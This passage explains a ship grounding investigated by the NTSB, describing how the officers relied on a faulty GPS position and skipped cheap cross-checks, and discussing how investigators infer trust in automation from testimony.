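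- **Water depth.** The depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship. Someone had left it set to zero, as the crew usually did in port, so it stayed silent as the ship crossed shallow water in its last hour.

The captain visited the bridge several times, but the plotted course and radar map he looked at both used the faulty GPS position. He said he did not check the GPS or Loran-C himself because his officers had reported seeing the buoys and the map showed the ship on course. He was therefore relying on his officers as well as the equipment.

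The NTSB blamed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the navigation system, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Overreliance here describes what the officers did; nobody had measured their trust before the accident, so investigators had to infer it from testimony. The clearest evidence comes from the second officer, who said he reported a buoy he had not seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". This suggests that he was confident in the GPS position, but he had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and may also have been reluctant to admit that he had missed a buoy.

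Testimony can also be wrong. The chief officer said he had compared the two receivers at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found their position readings only about a mile apart. This is hard to believe if the radar target he passed at 7.20 p.m. was a buoy 15 miles from the one he expected. He may have misread the receivers, misremembered the comparison or never made it.

The officers' confidence may have been reasonable given their experience. Earlier losses of the GPS signal had usually lasted only a few minutes, and the autopilot's loud alarm had usually sounded. They could have learned that no alarm meant an accurate position. Their mistake was to skip inexpensive checks when an error could cost so much. If comparing the receivers takes $5 of an officer's time and a grounding costs $7 million, the comparison is worth making whenever it has more than about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of preventing a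 grounding, so even an officer who was 99.99% confident in the GPS could have good reason to look at the Loran-C.

Investigators also start from a voyage that went wrong. Officers who skip the same checks on other voyages usually reach port safely, and nobody investigates them. To find out whether officers who trust their equipment more also check it less, researchers would have to question and observe crews on ordinary voyages.
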